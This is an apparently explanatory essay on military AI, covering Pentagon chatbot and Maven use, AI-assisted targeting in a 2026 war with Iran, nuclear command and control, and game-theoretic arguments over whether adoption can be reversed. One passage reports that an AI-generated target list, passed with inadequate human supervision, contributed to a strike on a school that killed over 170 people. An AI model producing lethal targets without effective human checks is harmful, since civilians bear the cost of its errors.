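# Can military AI be reversed, and does it raise the risk of nuclear war?

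## Military AI, nuclear command and the three claims

Military AI means the AI systems that armed forces use, from chatbots that draft memos to software that helps choose bombing targets. The best-known American programme, Project Maven, dates from 2017, but two things changed in 2025 and 2026. Large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions, analyse and plan in words, reached more than a million US military staff, and the United States fought an air war against Iran in which AI software helped choose thousands of targets. The United States and China, which lead in this technology, both have nuclear weapons, and in each country the conventional and nuclear forces share some sensors, networks and officers.

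Some military advisers and officers argue that armed forces can no longer give up AI. Others warn that its spread makes nuclear war more likely. Some analysts doubt that governments invest in it for the security reasons they give. People often treat these claims as one, although any of them can be true while another is false.

Whether military AI can be reversed is a separate question from whether it raises the risk of nuclear war. If an army relies on AI to schedule its trucks and spare parts until nobody in uniform can do the work by hand, adoption is irreversible in practice, but the chance of nuclear war might not change. If a state installs a program that scores missile warnings, finds it unreliable and removes it after two years, adoption was reversible, but those two years could still have been very dangerous. The motives for adopting a system don't settle either question. A contractor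 can lobby successfully to put a harmless tool in every headquarters, and a state can install a dangerous one in a command bunker because it honestly fears a rival.

"Irreversible" here means only that armed forces cannot give up AI once they have it. Someone can believe that adoption was inevitable, or that undoing it would cost a great deal, without believing that it is irreversible.

### What armed forces use AI for in late 2026

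Most of what outsiders know about military AI concerns the United States, because the Pentagon publishes figures. Its officials usually give them at conferences and in interviews where they are promoting the technology, and few of the figures have been independently checked.

Office work is the military use of AI farthest from nuclear weapons, and it has the most users. In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models. It began with Google's Gemini and later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that early users liked it for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted that it could do much more. After two months the Pentagon counted a million unique users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*.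 On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports these figures and Mazol's plan to bring such models to the secret and top-secret networks.

A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so at least one of the two numbers is imprecise or out of date. Even the lower number is far higher than the roughly 80,000 people who both men say used such tools before.

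The number of users is weak evidence of the work's value, and Rogelberg (2026) found in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that its quality was still unproven in June. Most evidence of benefits comes from single cases reported by the people who built the tools. For example, an Army captain said that an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps by itself) had cut a cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reported that technical staff also built dozens of prototype apps during the Iran war, working beside the operators at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies.

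The main American tool for intelligence analysis is the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Project Maven started with a narrow task, finding objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Officials say it now processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

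The same platform serves planning and targeting. CSIS describes how a computer-vision model finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the label. The user then selects the target, and the software lists the available aircraft or weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Tech Brew points out that Maven does not launch weapons itself. It is a decision-support system, which gives commanders assessments or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to a person.

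CSIS cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is the most striking public measure of how many staff the system saves, though it comes from exercises. Israel has also used AI to generate targets. A former chief of staff said that one system in Gaza could produce around 100 targets a day, while Tech Brew reports that about 50 a year were produced before.

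The war with Iran, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and was the first large test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). At the peak, users went through about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day.

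It is harder to establish how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say only that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. These different comparisons suggest there is no agreed baseline. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

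Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise the first day's targets, whereas a source familiar with its military use told CBS News that it mainly sifted intelligence reports and that people directed the targeting. Both accounts could be right if the target lists were based on reports that Claude had summarised. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* gives Grok a leading role instead, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement that Claude had supplied Maven's language functions until then.

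On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary assessment by Central Command that American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both accounts can be true, because the map was already wrong before any software used it. It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

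Maven has spread further since. Every US combatant command uses it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its extension to supply chains, force readiness and budgets. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. A March 2026 memo ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release. Office software and combat software are therefore no longer clearly separate, since one platform may hold both a unit's spare-parts data and its target list.

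Drones are more closely connected to nuclear forces. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) is the fullest public account of AI's links to nuclear forces. The survey, by Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that AI has steered drones in Ukraine and that the United States is testing AI-piloted aircraft, including the XQ-58A Valkyrie, that could fly with or in support of nuclear-capable aircraft. It also lists Chinese systems with autonomous or swarming functions, including the GJ-11 combat drone and uncrewed surface and underwater vessels.

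Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and analysts that report whether a missile attack is under way. China is thought to be building a layered early-warning network that includes over-the-horizon radars and satellites. Saalman lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that incorporate AI. Much of her evidence comes from technical journals, media and industry reports, because Beijing publishes principles but few operational details.

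The known uses of AI in nuclear command are modest. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability since 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They did mention AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Saalman adds diagnostics, maintenance and management of the warhead stockpile, but cautions that some of the American reports she used show only where AI may be in place.

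Less is publicly known about Russia. Ukrainian military intelligence has described Russian drones that recognise targets with onboard software, and Russia has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Russia discloses almost nothing about AI in its early-warning or command systems.

Governments disclose less about military AI the closer it gets to nuclear weapons, but they also withhold basic facts about its conventional uses. The Pentagon has not published Maven's error rate in the Iran war or how often officers rejected its suggestions. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, it raised the number of AI companies on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and CSIS could not determine which of their models would be used in Maven. The US government did not release a nuclear posture review in 2025, so its last full public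 statement on the subject dates from 2022. The United States, China and Russia have not disclosed what software, if any, sorts the signals in their warning centres.

### How a state decides to use nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. The American system is the best documented. Its designers planned mainly for a surprise attack by long-range missiles, which take about half an hour to fly between continents, or less if a submarine fires them from nearby.

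Nuclear command begins with detection. Infrared satellites pick up the hot exhaust of a rising missile soon after launch, and ground radars detect the warheads later in their flight. Software already processes these signals. Machine learning could help to distinguish attacks from fires, sunlight and test flights, or to combine data from more sensors than a person can follow.

Officers at a warning centre then have a few minutes to judge whether the signal is real, how many missiles there are and where they are heading. They compare sensors that work on different physical principles, since a single fault is unlikely to affect both. They also consider whether an attack makes sense in the current political situation. An AI system could attach a probability to the warning, and a language model could summarise intelligence reports on the other side's preparations.

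If the warning holds up, senior commanders brief the leader and present options from plans that their staffs wrote in advance. AI could contribute to this advice during the crisis, by proposing or ranking options, or years earlier, when planners drew up the target lists. Maven ranks options for conventional strikes, but there is no public evidence that it does so for nuclear ones.

In the United States, the decision to use nuclear weapons is made by the president, who may consult advisers but needs nobody's consent. The United States and China have both affirmed that humans must keep control of this decision. AI could still influence it by shaping what the leader sees and hears just before deciding.

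The last step is sending the order. The president proves his identity with a code, a command centre sends an encrypted message to the missile, submarine and bomber crews, and the crews check that it is genuine before acting on it. AI could guard these networks against intruders or route messages around damaged links. A state could also, in principle, build a system that sends the order without a person involved.

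China's chain of command may be shorter. Saalman cites a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, which places nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, which heads the Chinese armed forces. In a nuclear campaign, the commission's orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs conventional operations. Beijing has not published the procedure, so this is an outside reconstruction.

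A government that is losing a conventional war might consider using nuclear weapons first, even if it had received no warning of a missile attack. Its decision would then start with ordinary battlefield intelligence, where AI is already used.

### Escalation and second-strike capability

Wars can become nuclear in different ways, and AI could affect each differently. One way is deliberate escalation, in which a leader chooses to use nuclear weapons. For example, a state whose army is collapsing might fire one nuclear weapon at an airbase to frighten its opponent into a ceasefire.

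Inadvertent escalation happens when an act affects the opponent in a way nobody foresaw. The White House said US forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. In a nuclear-armed country, some of the same kinds of bunkers and radio links might also be used to send nuclear orders. If an attacker struck them to disable air defences, the defender might conclude that a strike on its nuclear forces had begun.

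Accidental escalation results from error or malfunction, as when a faulty computer reports missiles that do not exist and a leader launches missiles in response.

Whether a crisis pushes leaders towards any of this depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect it with submarines that are hard to find, launchers that move and silos that can withstand a near miss. Counterforce threatens that capability by targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities.

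Suppose a state has 200 warheads and its opponent expects to destroy 90 percent of them in a first strike. The remaining 20 could ruin many of the opponent's cities, so a first strike would not be worth the retaliation. The state could also wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real, because enough of its weapons would survive an attack. If the opponent expected to destroy 99 percent, only two warheads would remain, and missile defences might stop both. A first strike could then look feasible to the opponent, and the state would have reason to launch at the first sign of attack or to let local commanders fire without waiting for orders from the capital.

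A defender that believes the higher figure has the same reasons to hurry whether or not the opponent has that ability or wants to attack. Strategists therefore call a situation stable when neither side sees an advantage in striking first and neither fears that waiting will leave it unable to retaliate.

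## Why some military advisers say adoption cannot be undone

Few people who say military AI is here to stay use the word "irreversible". Some say that adoption is inevitable, others that nobody can stop the research, and others that an army without AI will lose its next war. Any of these, if true, would make AI hard to give up, but some are much better reasons than others.

### Who makes the argument

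Wunische made an early version of this argument in *AI Weapons Are Here to Stay*, soon after Google employees protested against their company's work for Project Maven. Wunische, a US Army veteran then studying for a doctorate at Boston College, argued that states keep a weapon if it works, whatever people think of its morality. His main evidence was a comparison of poison gas with submarines. Both arrived at about the same time, many people found both repugnant, and governments tried to restrict both, but only gas became taboo. Wunische argued that this was because gas was a poor weapon. Soldiers struggle to build up a thick enough cloud or to aim it, and the wind can blow it back over them.

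Wunische expected AI to follow the same path as the submarine, partly because it also helps with supply, training and intelligence. But two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and an army that followed the rule would drop an AI system that turned out not to work. Wunische never calls adoption irreversible, and the line about a genie that won't go back into its bottle comes from the summary above his article.

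Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, go further. Hill teaches strategic management, and Gerras, a retired colonel, teaches behavioural science. Writing in a personal capacity, they discuss "empowered military AI" in *Beyond Belief* (2024), meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They argue that AI will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war and that arms control will probably fail to stop such systems. In their view, human judgement has biological limits, and future battles will move too fast for a person to approve each step. They also think Russia and China have their own reasons to pursue these systems: shrinking working-age populations, regimes with cause to fear their own soldiers, and worry about an American lead.

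Even so, Hill and Gerras say the United States would conclude that further spending was not worthwhile if decades of honest research and hundreds of billions of dollars failed to produce machines that beat the best human experts. They also want new forms of arms control to develop alongside the technology, a proposal that assumes states can still refuse some uses of it.

In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Michèle Flournoy, a former US undersecretary of defense for policy, rejected calls for a pause in AI development. She wrote that stopping American progress was "impossible" because the mathematics is everywhere, many people have the skills, and both creativity and profit drive the work. She also thought that trying would be a mistake because China could end up with the stronger military. Her claim was about research rather than military use, and much of her article explains why the Pentagon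 struggles to adopt AI at all: it has too few specialists, inflexible budgets, and purchasing staff who learned their trade on submarines and jets. She also cites a Pentagon requirement that staff be able to switch off AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

In Britain, the case rests on the danger of falling behind. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, said in June 2026 that Britain would have a clear advantage if it kept pace with the newest models. "If we don't, we'll lose," he added, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* shows that he was speaking to software engineers, investors and founders. General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that up to a third of the American military could be robotic within 10 to 15 years, according to Axios' *Gen. Mark Milley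 says we are amidst "the most fundamental change"* (2024). That forecast doesn't show that adoption is irreversible, since a force could reach that share and later reduce it.

Chinese officials have used similar language. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, attended conferences and private meetings in China in 2018. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he concluded that most of China's leadership saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and was pursuing it aggressively. He quotes Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, who called such use "inevitable" and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. The government was more cautious. Its 2019 defence white paper, discussed in Elsa Kania's report for Brookings (2020), placed "intelligentised" warfare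 "on the horizon" and warned of a growing technological gap between China and its rivals.

Russian statements on AI are mostly about power. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leading nation in AI would rule the world. That belief gives a state a motive to adopt AI, but it isn't evidence that the state could not stop.

In this debate, "irreversible" often describes something other than military adoption of AI. *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates Technology Race* (2025) uses it for the technological edge that China or Russia might gain. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* uses it for the risks that governments should address in time. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* comes closest to an outright claim of permanence, saying that the genie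 "cannot be put back in". Its evidence is that anyone can buy small drones and phones with facial recognition, so the claim is more about the availability of components than the habits of armies.

Several of these people earn money from military AI. Flournoy discloses that she had advised Shield AI, which makes AI-piloted drones, and was advising Rhombus Power, whose software helps US Strategic Command track nuclear-armed missiles. Zeng's company sells weapons. Tyler Saltsman runs EdgeRunner AI, which makes small models that run without an internet connection. In an interview carried in the Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that AI will inevitably become part of military decision-making and that the Pentagon should prefer models of this kind. These interests are a reason to check the arguments more carefully, but they do not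 make the arguments wrong.

### What would hold an army to its software

Lock-in is a state in which leaving a technology costs more than staying with it, even for those who wish they had never adopted it. Suppose an army replaces most of a planning staff with software, then finds that the software's mistakes cost it $10 million a year more than the old staff did. If rebuilding the staff would cost $100 million, the army would need ten years to recover the money, so a government that plans five years ahead will keep the software. Lock-in is weaker than irreversibility because the government could still abandon the software, and a bad enough failure might persuade it to.

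Much of the difficulty of giving up military AI would come from lost skills. In the army exercises described earlier, about 20 people with Maven matched a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An army that moved the rest to different jobs would have to find and train replacements to work without the software, and after a generation it might have nobody left to teach them. Knighton wants a change of this kind. He told his audience that headquarters are now "people enabled by technology" and should become "technology enabled by people". The British government has given his new taskforce £100 million to speed up adoption, according to *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. Saltsman warns that officers who rely too heavily on AI may stop thinking for themselves.

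The loss of skills is still mostly a forecast. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, so nearly everyone who uses it to write memos also knows how to write them without it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, observed that leading militaries often struggle with disruptive inventions because it is hard to argue for change inside an organisation that believes it is already ahead. This slows adoption and keeps older methods in use for longer. An army can slow the loss of skills further by holding regular exercises without the software.

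Civilian technology creates a different difficulty, because a government can scrap its missiles and close the factory but cannot withdraw knowledge that universities and companies use every day. CNAS (2022) concluded for this reason that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, while bans or limits on particular uses remain possible. Wunische's own example also suggests that limits are possible, since most armies do without poison gas although every industrial country has a chemical industry. The spread of civilian AI therefore doesn't force an army to use it, but it does make a promise to stop less convincing, because a state that gave up an AI system could rebuild it quickly from commercial parts.

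Some ingredients of AI are also less widespread than the mathematics Flournoy mentions. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found complaints in Chinese journal articles on military AI about shortages of data, high-end chips, and staff with technical training and security clearances. An army that depends on scarce chips can lose access to its most capable models without choosing to.

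Dependence on suppliers could also keep an army from giving up AI. Every American combatant command now uses Palantir's Maven. The language models inside Maven are easier to replace than Maven itself, and the Pentagon brought in more companies after its dispute with Anthropic. This shows that an army can reduce its dependence on one model supplier, but it is little evidence of whether an army could do without such models, because the Pentagon replaced one source of AI with several others.

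Governments can also hurt their suppliers by cancelling contracts. In a survey by the trade association techUK, 73 percent of British defence technology firms said they had seen contracts suspended or cancelled in the previous six months, according to City AM. The firms want more public money, and the survey did not separate AI from other products. Still, a government that can cancel contracts on this scale is not locked in by them.

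AI models are also hard to inspect, even for the armies that own them. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on a plan that all their training led them to expect would fail. A system whose reasoning nobody can follow might produce such a plan, and the plan might work. Officers who can't tell why the software recommends something will find it hard to judge whether they would do better without it, so they may keep using it as a precaution. But they may also reject it, and Saltsman uses the same opacity as an argument against large commercial models. It is not clear which reaction would be more common.

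### The pace of war

Hill and Gerras's most urgent point is about speed. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." On this view, a staff without AI would be like a chess player who needs an hour per move against an opponent who needs a second. CNAS (2024) expects that competition over autonomous weapons will probably lead to war at machine speed and beyond human control. If so, an army that went back to staff work without AI could not survive.

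Tests so far give a more mixed picture. Military Strategy Magazine reports that in US Army War College experiments with staff officers from the Army's northern command, language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. These limits apply to planning systems built on language models alone, and they may not last, because designers can add calculators and mapping software. Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the same college as Hill and Gerras, drew a different lesson from many wargames. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they say that AI is good at processing data and speeding up routine work but can rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous. American commanders take a middle position in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*,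 which is that AI should speed up the steps from finding a target to striking it (the kill chain) but not control them.

In the war with Iran, American forces struck targets very quickly, but they were attacking a much weaker opponent and largely set the pace themselves. The campaign is evidence that AI can help a staff work faster, but it doesn't show whether a slower American staff would have lost.

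Speed also matters only relative to the rival's speed. If both sides took a day to plan a strike, neither would be at a disadvantage. The argument about speed therefore depends on what the rival does, as does the fear that the rival will not stop.

### Two states and one choice

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe and lead them to respond in kind. For example, a state might buy software that finds a neighbour's mobile missile launchers, in order to protect its cities from them. The neighbour sees that its launchers are now easier to destroy and buys the same software. Both states have then spent money and are in more danger than before.

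Software makes reversal harder because outsiders can't see it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. CNAS similarly notes that once a drone can steer itself to a target, letting it choose the target is a small technical step. A satellite photograph would not show whether a drone can choose its own targets.

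A simple game shows when such fears make adoption hard to undo. Two states each choose whether to adopt a military AI system or restrain themselves. A higher number means a better result for state A, and state B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Choices | Adopting alone is best | Shared restraint is best |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts, B restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both adopt | 2 | 2 |
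| A restrains, B adopts | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of rivals who would both gain from cooperation but can't rely on it. If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. A does better by adopting in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both adopt and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use nearly the same table to present the reasoning of people who want their country to race for AI that matches humans at every mental task, and then argue against that reasoning.

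The same numbers apply to giving AI up. Once both states have it, one that abandons it alone falls from 2 to 1, while two that abandon it together rise from 2 to 3. Rivalry of this kind can make it irrational to withdraw alone, but it also gives both sides a reason to withdraw together, so it supports only the much narrower claim that neither side can stop unless the other does.

Rivals usually face each other for decades, and that changes the result. Let *d* be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year, so that at *d* = 0.5 next year's payoff counts half as much. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other adopts, then adopts permanently. Continued restraint is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). Adopting first brings 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, for a total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The two totals are equal at *d* = 0.5, and above that restraint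 is worth more. At *d* = 0.8, a state gets 15 from continued restraint and 12 from adopting first.

This assumes that each side discovers cheating within a year. If discovery takes three years, the cheat collects 4 three times before the punishment starts, and restraint holds only if *d* is at least 0.79. In general, *d* raised to the power of the delay in years must be at least one half. If nobody ever discovers the cheating, restraint fails however patient the two states are. A scholar at a Chinese military think tank told Allen that he favoured something like arms control for AI but thought it would be uniquely difficult, since AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily". The difficulty will vary with the use. For example, inspectors would be more likely to notice a new warning radar than a change in the software behind it.

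A state may also believe that the first year decides everything. If a rival could gain a permanent edge, the threat of later punishment would not deter it, and the game would in effect have one round. This belief may be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether even the winner of a race for human-level AI could dominate the losers. Wunische, who thinks AI weapons are here to stay, expects countermeasures to keep them from overturning modern warfare. The shorter an advantage lasts, the more the game resembles a repeated one, in which later punishment can deter.

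The right-hand column swaps the two highest payoffs, so that a state does best when neither side has the system. This could be true of a system that endangers its owner, such as warning software that might lead a leader to launch missiles by mistake. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If B restrains itself with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from adoption, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 50 percent.

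That threshold depends on the numbers chosen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a state that holds back alone a payoff of 0 rather than 1, which means *A* would need to be more than two-thirds sure of *B*. They warn readers not to put much weight on anything except the order of the payoffs. That order probably differs between military uses, so no single game describes military AI as a whole. Software that speeds up conventional targeting gives its owner an edge over a rival without it, which fits the middle column. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons without a human order fits the right-hand column better, at least for a state that is confident its forces would survive an attack.

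### Whether saying so makes it so

The main objection to calling adoption inevitable is that doing so helps make it happen. Paul Scharre of CNAS has made this objection for years. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* reports his warning that treating AI as an arms race creates a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also doubts that "arms race" is the right term. In an interview with Rodriguez, he said AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which armed forces can make good use of the technology.

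In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, talk doesn't change a state's best choice, because adoption is better for it whatever the other side does. The objection applies when a state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose shared restraint is the best outcome and A thinks B is 60 percent likely to hold back. Restraint is then worth 2.8 to A and adoption 2.6. If speeches and articles about inevitability lower A's estimate to 40 percent, restraint is worth 2.2 and adoption 2.4, so A adopts even though neither side's technology has changed.

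Some evidence suggests that such talk reaches the other side. Allen found that Chinese government organisations routinely translated and analysed American think-tank reports on AI, and often cited them in their own. Brookings adds that Chinese military scientists study American strategy closely when they assess their own needs. Hill and Gerras argue for American development partly because of what they expect Russia and China to do. Planners in each country can therefore cite those in the other as proof that nobody will stop. In this way the prediction could help make itself true, though nobody has measured how many purchases it has caused.

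Defenders of the inevitability view reply that rivals would go ahead with military AI anyway. Allen reports that Chinese planners saw a chance to leap past American strengths such as aircraft carriers at lower cost, and a quieter debate in Washington would not remove that hope. China did back a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but defined them so narrowly that Allen judged the ban useless. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that states regulate weapons only when they share a political interest in doing so. Hill and Gerras add that "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms."

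The reply is convincing about some adoption, since China would probably be buying AI for its forces even if no American had ever called it inevitable. But Chinese officials also told Allen that they feared an arms race, misread signals and accidental escalation, and Fu Ying, a senior figure in China's parliament, publicly called for cooperation to prevent the threat. People who see reasons to adopt military AI but also fear its dangers could still go without particular systems if they expected their rivals to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that anyone has that certainty and point out that a state's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

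## Why states invest: stated security reasons and other explanations

The two-state game assumes that governments adopt military AI because they fear what a rival will do. A government that buys it mainly to please contractors or to look modern might keep buying it after the rival stopped. An agreement between the two states would then achieve much less than the game implies.

Political scientists had this argument about nuclear weapons long before AI. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), Scott Sagan of Stanford University described three explanations. In the security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a military threat that it cannot meet in another way. Sagan objected that most of his colleagues thought this explanation was obviously right. In his domestic politics model, the push comes from people inside the state who stand to gain, such as scientists who want funds,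 officers who want a new mission and politicians who want votes. In his norms model, leaders build the bomb because they think a modern or great power ought to have one.

The models can lead to different explanations of a single case, such as India's. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and the security model suggests that India should have hurried to match it. India waited until 1974 to conduct its own test, when Indira Gandhi's government was in domestic political trouble, and her popularity rose afterward. Sagan thought domestic politics explained that timing better than the Chinese threat did. French leaders saw the bomb as a mark of national greatness. Sagan preferred the norms model for France because other European states faced the same Soviet threat and did not build a bomb.

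A government decides only a few times whether to build a nuclear weapon, but it makes thousands of separate decisions about AI software, and its reasons for buying a targeting system may differ from its reasons for buying a chatbot. Sagan's models leave out saving labour, a motive that hardly arose with the bomb. An army would like software that replaces most of a targeting staff even if it had no particular enemy in mind.

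The models still make testable predictions about AI. If security drives the investment, spending should rise when rivals gain new abilities, states without a serious threat should spend little, and governments should buy systems that would help against the enemy they name. If domestic politics drives it, spending should match the interests of the firms, military services and politicians who want it, and should continue even if the enemy changes. If norms drive it, governments should measure themselves against other countries, prefer domestic technology and publicize their systems widely, even where the military need is slight.

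### The official reasons

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the American reasons for investing in military AI in a memo of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) adopted as its AI strategy. He wrote that AI would redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade, and that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He told the armed forces to build on their existing lead over "our adversaries", but named no rival state in the public text. The memo's classified annex may be more specific.

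Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". In one, called Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The Department of War states in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* that the goal is to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

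In a speech launching the strategy, Hegseth gave a more anxious reason, saying the Pentagon had been "running a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead*. The speech and the memo are compatible, since a country can be ahead and still fear that others will catch up. But neither includes an estimate of what any rival can do, so the fear is hard for an outsider to check.

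Chinese leaders also give security reasons, but they argue from military weakness. In its 2019 defence white paper, China admitted that its armed forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. The paper also referred to "intelligentised" warfare, Chinese strategists' term for warfare in which AI runs through sensors, weapons and command, as computer networks did in the previous stage of modernisation. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 that China should speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Both Xi and the white paper set the goal of "world-class" forces by the middle of the century. That goal fits the security model, since a weaker state has reason to catch up, but it also fits the norms model, since it is defined by comparison with other powers rather than by a particular danger.

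Britain's official reasons are similarly mixed, and each of Sagan's models could explain some of them. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) warned that adversaries were investing in AI. The ministry aimed to adopt the technology "at pace and scale", strengthen the British AI industry, shape how other countries develop AI, and become the world's most effective and influential defence organisation for its size.

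The security model easily explains India's interest in military AI, since India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. It explains less well how India presented the results. In July 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products for the armed forces at a single event, as part of the celebrations for 75 years of independence. India probably chose the number to match the anniversary rather than a military need, though some of the products may have been useful.

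All these statements are weak evidence of why states invest, because officials write them for parliaments, voters, allies and enemies, and few would admit in public to buying a weapon for prestige or to benefit a contractor. Public strategies show which reasons a government considers respectable, but only spending records can show whether those reasons influence what it buys.

### Safety or dominance

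Some sceptics say that the United States seeks dominance and calls it safety. American officials openly use the word "dominance". Hegseth's memo has "America's Military AI Dominance" in its first heading, and the Department of War promises "military dominance for decades to come" in the slides of its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

A state can want dominance for the sake of safety, because being much stronger than a rival gives it some protection when it cannot be sure of the rival's intentions. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser to argue that making a rival less secure can sometimes strengthen deterrence, and that arming can be rational even when the rival will arm in response. In other cases the state would do better to hold back or negotiate.

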